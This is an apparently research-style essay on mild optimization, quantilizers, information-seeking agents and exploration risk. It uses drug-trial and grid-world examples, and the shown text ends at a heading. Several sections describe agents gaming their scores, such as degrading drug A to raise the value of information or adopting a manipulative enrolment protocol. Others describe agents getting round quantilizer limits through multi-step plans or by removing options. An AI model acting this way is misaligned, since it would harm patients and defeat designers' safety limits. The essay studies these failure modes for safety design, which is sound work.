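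In the proof, if an agent gives up on a course of action after a thousand attempts, there is another possible environment where everything up to that point is the same but the next attempt brings perfect rewards forever. An agent that must eventually do well in that environment too has to try everything infinitely often. If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

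This applies to a Thompson sampler, which explores by drawing beliefs at random, and to two agents that explore by maximizing expected information gain. It doesn't apply to an agent that explores only when the expected benefit exceeds the risk. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, an agent can take a sure reward of 0.50 or retry an action that has failed every time so far. After enough failures, one more attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring and never finds out whether the action would have worked. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

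Cohen and colleagues also built an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. At each step, Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn from watching the mentor act for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. The mentor chooses the exploratory actions, so expected information gain determines only when exploration happens. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn, and that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

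In tests, Mentee moved through a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

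When Mentee acts on its own, it follows the plan with the highest expected long-term reward. That plan can include experiments, because the best experiment is the first step of the best plan. Mentee could run the perfect trial of drug B without consulting anyone, and it could build the robotic laboratories if it believed that doing so was part of the best plan. Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that its exploration is as safe as the mentor, and they warn that a mistaken generalization could still destroy the agent while it pursues reward. The experiments most valuable to a distant goal are the ones Mentee is most likely to run without the mentor.

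A less capable mentor makes this worse. If the mentor always prescribes drug A, the guarantee amounts to only a 0.60 chance of recovery, and Mentee learns nothing about drug B by watching. It then has to either investigate drug B by itself, without protection, or forgo the drug.

Cohen and colleagues also discuss letting the mentor veto actions instead of taking over. They consider this the better method if mentors can recognize danger, but doubt that mentors can do so in complex environments. A dangerous series of actions may be too complicated and unfamiliar for a mentor ever to take, yet the mentor may still fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it. For example, a scientist who would never have thought of the robotic laboratories might approve the plan for them.

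## Does the danger come from the goal or from the maximizing?

Most of these limits restrict an agent that still pursues a goal in the world. If the goal is the source of the danger, designers could instead remove it from the agent's score and let the agent maximize what is left. An agent whose goal is to cure Parkinson's disease has a reason to build robotic laboratories, while one that chooses experiments only for what they reveal might seem to have none.

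### Information as a kind of utility

In *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, Bernardo (1979) argued that scientists are usually advised to choose the experiment with the highest expected utility, but rarely have a clear idea of what their results will be worth. They can maximize expected information instead. This still maximizes expected utility, because expected information gain is the value of information for an agent whose final decision is what beliefs to report and whose payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth.

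*Optimal experimental design* explains that the logarithm follows from requiring the payoff to be proper, meaning that people do best on average by reporting what they believe, and local, meaning that it depends only on the probability they gave to what turns out to be true. Suppose the doctor believes with probability 0.8 that drug B is the good one, and her payoff is the probability she reported for the truth. Reporting 0.8 gives her an average payoff of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but reporting certainty gives her 0.80, so she exaggerates. If her payoff is instead the logarithm of that probability, false certainty brings an infinite loss, and her best report is 0.8.

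Before the 80%-accurate test, the doctor reports even odds and gets a payoff of log₂ 0.5 = −1. After it, she reports 0.8 for the more likely cure rate, and her average payoff is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72. The test therefore improves her payoff by 0.28, which is both its EIG in bits and its VOI for the task of reporting. Its VOI for the task of prescribing is 0.09. *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* (2019) extends the result to other payoffs, which lead to other measures of information.

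EIG and VOI therefore differ in the task the information serves, and an agent can maximize either one. Replacing VOI with EIG changes what the agent optimizes for but doesn't make it optimize any less strongly.

### How much relevance changes the choice

The direction can matter a lot. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (Feng and Marzouk, 2019) gives an example that can be solved exactly. An experimenter sets a dial *d* between 0 and 1. One instrument measures a quantity θ with signal strength *d*, and another measures an unrelated quantity η with signal strength 1 − *d*. Both quantities have a variance of 1 before the experiment, and both instruments have noise with variance σ².

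EIG about θ = ½ log( 1 + *d*² / σ² )

EIG about both = ½ log( (*d*² + σ²) ((1 − *d*)² + σ²) / σ⁴ )

An experimenter who cares only about θ sets the dial to 1, and one who cares equally about θ and η sets it to ½. If the noise variance is 0.01, a setting of 1 gives 3.33 bits about θ and nothing about η, while a setting of ½ gives 2.35 bits about each. Someone who needs only θ would therefore lose almost 30% of the available information about it by setting the dial to ½.

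By the formulas, the middle setting is best for the experimenter who cares about everything only if the noise variance is below 1/8. With noisier instruments, splitting the signal leaves both measurements too weak, so she does best to put all the signal into one of them. If she happens to pick θ, the two scores lead to the same experiment.

Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, simulate a contaminant that spreads from an unknown point in a square with sides of length 1. If the aim is to locate the source with one sensor, the best positions lie on a ring about 0.2 from the centre. If the aim is to predict the later concentration near the top-left corner, the best position moves towards that corner. But the best sensors aren't always near what is being predicted. To predict how much contaminant will cross the right-hand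 edge, the best pairs of sensors tend to run from the top left to the bottom right. *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) also finds that the two aims favour different sensors.

Even a small change to the goal can change the experiment. Cheng, Huan and Pan (2026), in *Variational Goal-Oriented Optimal Experimental Design for Mixed-Distribution Quantities of Interest*, look for the test wave that reveals most about how much of the time a ship will roll past a safety limit. The best wave for a limit of 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) differs from the best wave for 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees).

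*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) scores experiments by how good the final decision is. In an epidemic model, health officials can count infections on one day before they set quarantine rates. In a drug-dosing model, doctors can measure the concentration in a patient's blood once before they choose a dose.

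| Decision | Best time by EIG | Times with nearly the lowest decision cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine rates | Day 5 | About days 7–11 |
| Drug dose | Hour 17 | About hours 15–23 |

The EIG choice is outside the good range for the epidemic and inside it for the drug, although measuring at 22 or 23 hours generally gives a slightly lower cost than measuring at 17. Go and colleagues also prove, for a simplified class of problems, that their method assigns no value to information that can't affect the decision.

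Mild optimization loses very little when these ranges are wide. If any day from 7 to 11 is almost equally good, officials can pick one at random. A maximizer still picks the day with the lowest calculated cost, even if the difference is smaller than the model's errors. These studies show that the goal affects which experiment wins, but they don't test whether it makes the winner dangerous, because all the options (sensor positions, test waves and sampling times) are harmless.

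### An agent that wants only knowledge

One way to study an agent with no practical goal is to make information its entire utility function. The starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and follows the plan with the highest expected total future reward.

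The computer scientist Laurent Orseau defined knowledge-seeking agents by replacing the rewards with information. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) describe several versions in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and point out that, when implemented, they differ from the reward-maximizing agent only in their utility function. One version gets utility for reducing its uncertainty about the environment, so its expected utility from one observation is the EIG.

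Another version gets more utility the less probable an observation was. This works in a world without chance but goes wrong in one with real randomness. A fair coin gives such an agent 1 bit of surprise on every toss, so it could watch coin tosses forever. The agent that reduces uncertainty gains nothing from more tosses once it knows the coin is fair.

A knowledge-seeking agent can still have reasons to acquire resources. Suppose it faces 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions, each with an answer worth 1 bit. It has one laboratory, which answers one question a day. It can stop experimenting for ten days to build nine more.

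| Horizon | Bits without building | Bits with building |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5 | 0 |
| 11 days | 11 | 10 |
| 12 days | 12 | 20 |
| 100 days | 100 | 900 |

An agent that plans 11 days ahead keeps running experiments, and one that plans 12 days ahead builds. Damage to the biosphere would not change either column. The example depends on an open action space as well as a long horizon, because an agent that can only choose the next question cannot build anything. It also depends on scarce time, because with 1,000 days or more the agent could answer every question in its one laboratory and would build only if it preferred to know sooner.

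Curiosity does give the agent a reason to spare a species it hasn't studied, because wiping it out would destroy a source of information. But that reason disappears once the agent has learned everything it can from the species, and until then a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

A narrower goal could make this agent safer. If its only goal were to learn soon whether drug B works, it would run the trial on the first day and have no use for ten laboratories. It could gain at most 1 bit in total, compared with 1,000 bits for the agent whose goal is to know everything. Narrow goals aren't safe in general, as the system that keeps recounting its 1,000 paperclips shows, but removing the practical goal can lead an agent to seek more resources than before.

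Only part of this is proved. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, report Orseau's result that knowledge-seeking agents learn their environment perfectly in the limit. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about agents that end up destroyed or incapacitated covers two agents that maximize expected information gain. Neither result is about acquiring resources. The table is correct for the numbers it assumes, but there is only an argument, not a proof, that real agents would be in a similar position, with many open questions, too little time and some way to get more equipment.

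### Making the value of information the reward

Developers who want a research assistant that proposes valuable experiments might also reward an agent for VOI itself. This differs from rewarding it for the utility of the final decision, and it gives the agent an incentive to raise the stakes of that decision.

In the original example, drug B cures either 90% or 30% of patients, and a perfect trial is worth 0.15. If drug B instead cured either 100% or 20%, its average would still be 0.60, the same as drug A's. With a perfect trial, the expected chance of recovery would be 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80, so the trial would be worth 0.20.

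In that case the patients also benefit, because the doctor can use the better drug when it works and avoid it when it doesn't. The next table adds a case where the patients don't benefit. Drug A now cures only 50% of patients, perhaps because the agent has let the supply deteriorate, and drug B cures either 90% or 10%.

| Drug A | Drug B | Recovery if the doctor decides now | Recovery after a perfect trial | VOI |
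|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% or 30% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 100% or 20% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 90% or 10% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

An agent rewarded for VOI prefers the situation with the deteriorated drug to the original one, although fewer patients recover. VOI subtracts the value of deciding now. This is harmless while the decision problem is fixed, but an agent that can change the problem can raise its score by making the doctor's current options worse.

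This fault lies in the score, because an agent that maximized recoveries would never prefer the last row to the first, however hard it optimized. VOI is a sound way to rank experiments for a given decision, but it is a poor goal in itself.

### Information when the model is wrong

Both EIG and VOI rely on a model that predicts each experiment's results. If the model is wrong, maximizing information can produce misleading data, even when every experiment is harmless. Unlike the optimizer's curse, this problem can occur without any noise in the estimated scores.

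Suppose the doctor wants to know how a drug's effect depends on the dose, from 0 to 10 mg, and her model assumes a straight line. If her prior beliefs are vague, two measurements provide the most information when they are as far apart as possible, because that fixes the slope most precisely. So she tests 0 and 10 mg. In reality, the effect rises to 100 at 5 mg and falls back to zero at 10 mg, where the drug becomes toxic. Apart from noise, she finds no effect at either dose and concludes that the drug doesn't work. Repeating the measurements only makes her more certain. If she had chosen doses at random, she would probably have noticed the peak.

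Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain that such methods are vulnerable because they use the model both to choose the data and to interpret them, so an error in the model does damage at both steps. They also summarize work by Sloman and colleagues (2022), who found that in some settings the prediction error depends both on how wrong the model is and on how far the chosen experiments differ from the cases where people will use the model.

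Tang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the prediction error. One factor in it is the largest value of

how often a case comes up in use ÷ how often it comes up in the training data

The error also depends on whether mistakes from too little data add to the model's built-in error or partly cancel it. EIG accounts for neither factor. When Tang and colleagues added terms for both, their method made better predictions than methods that selected data only for how informative it was.

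For the straight-line model, the ratio is infinite, because patients will take 5 mg and the doctor never tests that dose. Quantilizing may not help, since a quantilizer never runs the options it ranks below its cutoff. But if the doctor draws one dose in ten at random from those that patients will take, every dose appears in the data at least a tenth as often as in use, so the ratio can't exceed 10.

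This is close to a rule that takes the top-scoring experiment nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise, which gives almost no protection against a rare disaster. Avoiding disaster requires a limit on how often the agent runs unusual experiments, while learning from a wrong model requires a minimum for ordinary ones. If the base distribution matches the cases in use, the agent can meet both requirements by quantilizing nine times out of ten and drawing from the whole base distribution otherwise. With *q* = 0.1, each experiment is then between 0.1 and 9.1 times as likely as under the base distribution.

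Improving the score also helps. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces EIG with a measure that depends less on the exact form of the model. The new measure can match the standard method when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong. The agent still maximizes, so the score caused at least part of the problem.

An agent can also check whether any of its models fits. Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, note that standard Bayesian design assumes the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Their system chooses experiments and withdraws its conclusions if even the best model fits the results badly. In tests with three drug mechanisms missing from its library, it first settled on a wrong mechanism and later retracted it.

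Shah and Kartik also applied the check to 40 positive claims from A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory. It flagged all 4 claims that a manual review had found inconclusive, and passed 32 of the 36 that the review had confirmed. Flagging eight claims at random would catch all four less than once in a thousand tries, so this was probably not luck, but the sample is small. The check also detects only errors that appear in the data, so it would miss the doctor's error, because her two measurements fit her straight line perfectly.

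### An experiment that would separate the two causes

Existing studies vary either the score or the selection rule. Carey kept misleading scores fixed and compared maximizers with quantilizers. The studies of sensors and sampling times compared scores but always chose the highest-scoring design, and none of the designs was dangerous. To find out whether the goal or the maximizing causes the harm, researchers would have to vary the score and the selection rule independently, while keeping the possible actions and the horizon the same.

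The open-source code that Aslanides and colleagues released would be a good starting point. Their agents move around a grid with walls and reward dispensers, and can see only whether the neighbouring tiles are walls. An agent loses 1 point for crossing an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall, and a dispenser gives 100 points with some fixed probability. A researcher could add a machine that widens the agent's view but takes ten steps to build and destroys a garden that isn't counted in any score.

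Each agent would have one of three scores: points, information about which dispenser pays best, or information about the whole grid. For each score, one agent would maximize it, another would quantilize over complete plans, and a third would draw plans from the base distribution without using the score. The researcher would count how often each agent destroys the garden.

In the laboratory example, suppose the base distribution contains 10,000 equally likely plans for the next 100 days. One of them begins by building laboratories, and a tenth of the others test drug B on the first day. The table shows the chance that the agent builds the laboratories.

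| Score | Maximize | Quantilize, *q* = 0.01 | Ignore the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions answered | 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
| How soon the agent learns about drug B | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |

In the table, the agent builds only when the score ranks the harmful plan highest and the selection rule favours the highest-ranked plans. The score that ranks it highest is the one with no practical goal, so practical goals are not the main cause of the danger. Maximizing is not enough by itself either, because the maximizer that seeks points leaves the garden alone.

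The result could depend on details of the setup. If the garden is next to the best dispenser, an agent that seeks points may have more reason to destroy it than one that seeks information, so the researcher would need to average over many layouts. The code also uses approximations to make planning feasible, so its "maximizers" don't search every plan and might spare the garden only because they never found the plan that destroys it. Giving the agents more computing time would show whether that was the reason.

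## Does a mild final decision make the search for information mild?

An agent that quantilizes over complete plans applies the same mild rule to its experiments and to what it does with the results. Quantilizing only the final decision would be simpler, and it might also make the agent put less effort into gathering information. A doctor who will prescribe the better drug only two times in three, for example, has less reason to find out which drug is better than a doctor who will always prescribe it. No published work seems to have checked whether this holds for quantilizers, but the calculations are short enough to do by hand.

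### Why free information still helps

By Good's theorem, a free experiment never lowers a maximizer's expected utility. The same holds for a quantilizer if its base distribution *p* doesn't depend on the experiment's result. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility subject to a limit: it can give option *a* a probability of at most *p*(*a*)/*q*. The result doesn't change this limit, so the quantilizer could keep its old probabilities and do as well on average as it would without the experiment. It changes them only when that raises its expected utility.

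In symbols, if μ stands for the agent's beliefs, a quantilizer's expected utility is

V(μ) = max of Σ P(*a*) E[ utility of *a* | μ ], over all P with P(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q*

For any fixed P, the sum is a linear function of the beliefs. V is therefore the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which makes it convex, like the curve for the doctor's best decision. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, uses the same reasoning to show that VOI is never negative for any agent that picks the best of a set of actions. De Lara doesn't discuss quantilizers, but a quantilizer is such an agent if each permitted P counts as one action.

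Satisficers have no such guarantee. Suppose the doctor considers drug B first, accepts the first drug that she expects to cure at least 40% of patients, and gives B a one-in-ten chance of being the good one. B's expected cure rate is 36%, so she moves on to drug A, which cures 60%. Now suppose she gets the 80%-accurate test for free. The test comes out favourable 26% of the time, and a favourable result raises B's expected cure rate to 48%. She then accepts B without considering A. With the test, the average chance of recovery falls from 60% to 57%.

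A quantilizer can lose in a similar way if its base distribution changes. Suppose the base distribution imitates other doctors' prescriptions, which are evenly split between the two drugs. A trial makes drug B so well known that 90% of doctors prescribe it afterwards, whatever the trial shows. With *q* = 0.75 and the same one-in-ten chance that B is good, patients have a 0.52 chance of recovery without the trial and 0.40 with it. After a result unfavourable to B, the quantilizer ranks A first, but it can prescribe A at most 0.1/0.75 ≈ 13% of the time.

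A base distribution that follows the evidence has the opposite effect. Suppose the two cure rates for B are equally likely and 90% of doctors switch to whichever drug the trial shows to be better. The quantilizer then prescribes that drug every time, and the trial is worth as much to it as to a maximizer.

### The two drugs again

In the original example, drug B is equally likely to have a cure rate of 90% or 30%. With a fixed base distribution that gives each drug a probability of one half, and *q* = 0.75, the quantilizer prescribes the better drug with probability 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds, once it knows which drug is better. If it decides now, the drugs are tied because each gives a 0.60 chance of recovery. Under the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), options tied at the cutoff share the probability in proportion to the base distribution,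 so each drug gets one half.

If a perfect trial shows that B cures 90%, the chance of recovery is ⅔ × 0.90 + ⅓ × 0.60 = 0.80. If it shows that B cures 30%, the chance is ⅔ × 0.60 + ⅓ × 0.30 = 0.50. The average is 0.65, so the trial is worth 0.05 instead of 0.15. For the 80%-accurate test, the two chances are 0.72 and 0.54, which average 0.63, so the test is worth 0.03 instead of 0.09.

| *q* | Chance of choosing the better drug | VOI of perfect trial | VOI of 80%-accurate test | Worth running at a cost of 0.04 |
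|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Both |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Both |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Trial only |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.017 | 0.010 | Neither |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Both values shrink by the same factor in every row. To see why, suppose the doctor divides her patients into three equal groups and gives drug A to the first, drug B to the second, and the better drug to the third. Two thirds of her patients get the better drug, just as with *q* = 0.75. Information matters only for the third group, so every experiment is worth a third of what it was. A different base distribution would change the factor, but with two options the factor would still be the same for all experiments.

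The experiments' ranking therefore stays the same, and a selector that maximizes VOI still runs the perfect trial. This holds even with *q* = 0.99, when the score barely affects the final decision, because a free trial is still worth 0.0015.

This fits two general results about when information is worth more. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves that multiplying an agent's utility by a constant makes all information at least as valuable if and only if the constant is at least 1. Quantilizing between two drugs works like multiplying by a constant below 1. De Lara proves that all information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in a second only if the first amounts to the second plus a separate decision. For a maximizer, the separate decision is which drug to give the other two groups.

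### When costs make the search milder

This changes if running each experiment means losing the equivalent of 0.04. A maximizer would then gain from either one, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.75 would gain only from the trial. With *q* = 0.9 it would run neither. A milder final decision can therefore reduce the number of experiments. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes the same stopping point for agents that incur a loss for each signal they read. After enough signals, that loss exceeds the expected gain from reading one more.

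The selector has to take into account how the final decision will be made, though. Ordinary VOI assumes a maximizer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), for example, defines it as the improvement in the expected utility of a best-case rational agent. A program that used this definition would value the 80%-accurate test at 0.09 and give up 0.04 to run it. With *q* = 0.75 the test adds only 0.03, so the program would lose 0.01. The mild final decision would have no effect on the search.

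Large stakes can also outweigh the shrinkage. In the earlier example, with a billion patients and a doctor who is 99.9% sure of drug B, perfect information is worth 300,000 recoveries to a maximizer and 100,000 to a quantilizer with *q* = 0.75. That quantilizer loses almost 100 million expected recoveries by prescribing drug A one time in three, yet it would still sacrifice up to 100,000 to remove the last 0.1% of doubt.

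Only downsides included in the utility function have this effect. If the function omits harm to the biosphere and the robotic laboratories have few other downsides, a third of their VOI is still enough reason to build them.

### With three drugs the ranking can change

Suppose the doctor has three other drugs to choose from. Drug C cures 80% of patients. Drug D cures either 90% or 50%, and drug E either 80% or 10%, with even odds in each case. The base distribution gives each drug a probability of one third, and *q* is two thirds, so the quantilizer prescribes each of the two best-looking drugs half the time.

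| Experiment | VOI for a maximizer | VOI for the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect trial of drug D | 0.05 | 0 |
| Perfect trial of drug E | 0 | 0.025 |

A maximizer prescribes C unless it learns that D is better, and E can never beat C. The quantilizer's top two are C and D, and they stay that way whatever the trial of D shows, so the trial changes nothing. A good result for E would put it in the top two in place of D, whose expected cure rate is only 70%.

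Whitmeyer separates two factors that determine the value of information: how readily it changes the agent's decision, and how much the choice matters. With two drugs, quantilizing affects only how much the choice matters. With three, it also changes which facts affect the decision, because the quantilizer's choice depends on which drug ranks second and which ranks third.

A mild agent can therefore value information that is worthless to a maximizer. This is consistent with *Explanations are a Means to an End*, which shows that a best-case agent's performance is an upper limit for any agent with the same information. The limit applies to performance rather than improvement, so an agent that starts lower can gain more. After the trial of E, the quantilizer's patients have a 0.775 chance of recovery, which is still below the 0.80 that a maximizer achieves without any trial. The selector is no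 milder than before, because it now picks the trial of E as reliably as it used to pick the trial of D.

### Agents that aim to learn less

Most published work on this subject instead gives the agent an easier target. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, consider an agent that tries options one at a time and sees each one's exact value, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With a million options, the chance that the agent has tried the best one after *t* attempts is at most *t* in a million. But if it settles for the first option that scores at least 0.9, it needs about ten attempts on average. By their formulas, identifying the best option takes about 20 bits of information, and identifying the first good-enough one takes about 4.7.

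If each step counts 99% as much as the one before and there are infinitely many options, Thompson sampling loses 50 in total because it keeps trying new options forever. Their satisficing version loses at most 10.

This kind of mildness does limit the experiments. Suppose one option in 10,000 is disastrous to try. An agent that tries all million options causes about 100 disasters, while one that stops after about ten attempts has roughly a 0.1% chance of causing any. The 0.1% estimate holds if the agent tries options in an arbitrary order. If it starts with whichever looks most informative, and disastrous options look informative, even the first attempt could be a disaster.

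Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent set its own target. It picks the target that minimizes

bits of information needed + β × expected squared shortfall from the best option

where a larger β means that the designer cares more about performance. Applied to the original two drugs, a β of about 11 gives a familiar target: prescribe the better drug two times in three. Reaching this target takes only 0.08 bits of information about drug B. A test that is right two times in three would provide exactly that much, and a doctor who followed it faithfully would achieve a 0.65 chance of recovery.

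A quantilizer with *q* = 0.75 gets the same 0.65 from the perfect trial, which reveals a full bit. It gathers about twelve times as much information, then leaves most of it unused by randomizing. If gathering information causes the harm, aiming to learn less is the better method. But nothing limits how likely a doctor who always follows a weak test is to choose a given drug, so she lacks the quantilizer's protection if her score is wrong.

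A mild target doesn't make the choice of experiments mild either. A second paper by Arumugam and Van Roy, *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), combines these targets with information-directed sampling. The agent measures its lost reward and its information gain relative to the target instead of the best option. It needs fewer bits of information, but it still optimizes how it gathers them. In tests with 50 options, the easier targets gave small improvements over ordinary information-directed sampling in one of two settings and none in the other. This work aims for efficiency, and its experiments can do no harm beyond earning a low reward.

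Another approach puts a price on departing from a base distribution. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, point out that an antelope would be eaten before it had considered every escape route. Their bounded agent maximizes

expected utility − (1/α) × Σ P(*a*) log( P(*a*) / *p*(*a*) )

The sum measures how far deliberation has moved the agent's choices from the base distribution, and a larger α gives that distance less weight. The solution is the exponential rule weighted by the base distribution, with a temperature of 1/α. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) show in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that the agent can implement this rule by drawing random options until it accepts one, with better options more likely to be accepted. Adding options doesn't increase the expected number of draws if the mix of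 good and bad ones stays the same.

As with a quantilizer, free information never lowers the whole expression, because for any fixed P the expression is linear in the agent's beliefs. But information can lower the expected utility term. Suppose α is 20, the base distribution is even, and a free result will move the doctor's belief that drug B is good from 0.83 to either 0.70 or 0.97. Her patients' average chance of recovery falls from 0.794 to 0.792, because the less favourable result narrows the gap between the drugs' expected chances of recovery, and she then chooses the worse drug more often.

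Some work on mild agents leaves out information-gathering. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes agents that aim for a range of acceptable outcomes, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. The method assumes that the agent already has a model of its environment and can observe the environment's full state, so the agent has nothing to investigate. The paper suggests that a maximizing system could assign such goals as subtasks, which is the reverse of having a maximizer gather information for a mild decision-maker.

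### Harm from the decision and harm from the experiments

The quantilizer's limit on the final decision holds however much the agent learns. It applies after each possible result, so it also applies on average. By Ortega and Braun's measure, the decision is at most log₂(1/*q*) bits from the base distribution, which is 6.6 bits for *q* = 0.01.

The limit says nothing about harm done before the decision. In total,

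expected harm ≤ harm from the experiments + (1/*q*) × expected harm from a random base decision afterwards

Suppose a random decision from the base distribution does 1 unit of harm on average, the robotic laboratories do 1,000, and *q* = 0.1. Quantilizing the final decision limits the harm from that decision to at most 10 units on average. But if a maximizing selector builds the laboratories, the average total can still reach 1,010.

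Quantilizing only the final decision can even make the selector's choice worse. The enrolment protocol that turns away the sickest patients raises the recorded cure rate by 0.10 whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so its gain doesn't shrink when the final decision becomes milder.

| Option | Gain with a maximized decision | Gain with *q* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect trial of drug B | 0.15 | 0.05 |
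| Enrolment protocol | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 80%-accurate test of drug B | 0.09 | 0.03 |

A selector that maximizes the total gain would run the trial for a maximizing doctor but adopt the protocol for a mild one, because mildness reduces the value of honest information but not the reward from manipulation.

Experiments can also restore strong optimization by changing which options are available. Suppose the trial's plan includes sending the losing drug back to its manufacturer. Only the winner is left, so the quantilizer prescribes it every time, and the gain rises from 0.05 to 0.15. A maximizing selector would therefore prefer this plan to the ordinary trial. Removing the losing drug helps the patients if the score is right, but if the score ranked a harmful treatment first, the quantilizer would always prescribe that treatment.

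An agent can also get around the limit if its base distribution changes with the evidence. Suppose the base distribution imitates human researchers, and an experiment reveals an easy way to do something dangerous. If the share of researchers who would do it rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could do it up to 10% of the time, instead of up to 0.1%.

Designers could block both of these routes by fixing the base distribution and the list of options before any experiments begin, and having the agent do nothing if it draws an option that is no longer available. The agent would then gain nothing by making options unavailable. But it also couldn't use new treatments it discovers through its experiments, or learn from how people respond to the results. These precautions also wouldn't prevent the harm from the enrolment protocol or the robotic laboratories, which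 happens whatever the agent decides afterwards. To prevent that harm, designers would have to limit which experiments the agent can choose.

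## Does the protection last over many experiments, and what does it cost?

An agent that quantilizes its choice of experiment can make any experiment at most 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A research programme involves many choices, and the agent can apply up to this factor at each one.

### How the risk builds up

Suppose again that one in 10,000 of the protocols scientists would propose is disastrous. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 then has at most a 1% chance of running a disastrous one each time it chooses. If it makes 50 independent choices and the risk is 1% every time, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. For an agent that runs 50 of the scientists' proposals picked at random, that chance is about 0.5%.

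That risk is large, but at most 100 times the risk of working at random. When a single experiment does the harm by itself, the harms from separate choices add up, and the factor of 1/*q* applies to their sum.

The protection is much weaker against harm that takes several steps. Suppose that building the robotic laboratories takes five ordinary steps, such as leasing land and ordering robot arms, and that each has a probability of 1% under the base distribution when its turn comes. The probability of all five is then 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 draws each step from the top 1%. If the score always ranks the next step of the plan first, that step fills the entire top 1%, so the agent is certain to take all five steps, even though no single choice breaks the limit.

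In bits, the limit with *q* = 0.01 is 6.6 per choice, or about 330 over 50 choices. If each choice fixes six bits of a computer program, the agent has 64 possible pieces to choose from. When these are equally likely, each has a probability of about 1.6%, which is more than *q*, so a score could make the agent pick any given piece every time. After 50 choices, the agent could have written any 300-bit program that the score favoured.

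This can happen only if the score favours every step. A VOI calculation that looks far ahead can favour them all, because it includes the value of the later plan when it scores the first step. One that looks one step ahead would favour leasing the land only if the lease was informative by itself.

### Quantilizing whole programmes

The agent could instead rank complete programmes, each specifying what to do after every possible result, and draw one from the top fraction. The limit then applies once, however many steps a programme has. With *q* = 0.01, the probability of the five-step plan can rise from one in ten billion to at most one in a hundred million.

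A useful programme can also depend on several uncommon choices. If it needs five, each with a probability of 10%, its base probability is one in 100,000, so an agent that quantilizes whole programmes with *q* = 0.01 follows it at most 0.1% of the time.

| | Base distribution | Each step, *q* = 0.01 | Whole programme, *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one disastrous experiment in 50 | 0.5% | up to 39% | up to 50% |
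| Harmful plan of five steps, 1% each | 1 in 10 billion | up to 100% | up to 1 in 100 million |
| Useful programme of five steps, 10% each | 1 in 100,000 | up to 100% | up to 0.1% |

In the top row, programmes that contain a disastrous experiment make up 0.5% of the base distribution, so they could fill half of the top 1%. Quantilizing whole programmes protects strongly against unlikely combinations of steps, but the risk from a single bad experiment can still grow by the usual factor of up to 1/*q*. To keep that risk to at most 1%, the agent would need a *q* of at least 0.5, which means drawing from at least the top half of all programmes.

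This leaves little room for choosing good experiments. If the agent spreads 6.6 bits of selection evenly over 50 choices, each choice gets 0.13 bits, about the same as quantilizing every choice with *q* = 0.91. The agent would do little more than avoid the worst tenth of the proposals.

Carey's tests on control tasks, in which quantilizers always beat maximizers but only sometimes beat imitation, used this whole-programme method. The options were complete policies, and the quantilizers ranked entire human demonstrations and learned only from the best, which left little data. With *q* = 0.01, about 38 demonstrations remained for the hopping robot, where this quantilizer clearly beat imitation, but only 9 for a car that had to climb a hill and 4 for pinball, where it did not. Three tasks are too few to prove that the amount of data made the difference, but records of scientists' complete research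 programmes would be even scarcer.

### Many programmes with the same flaw

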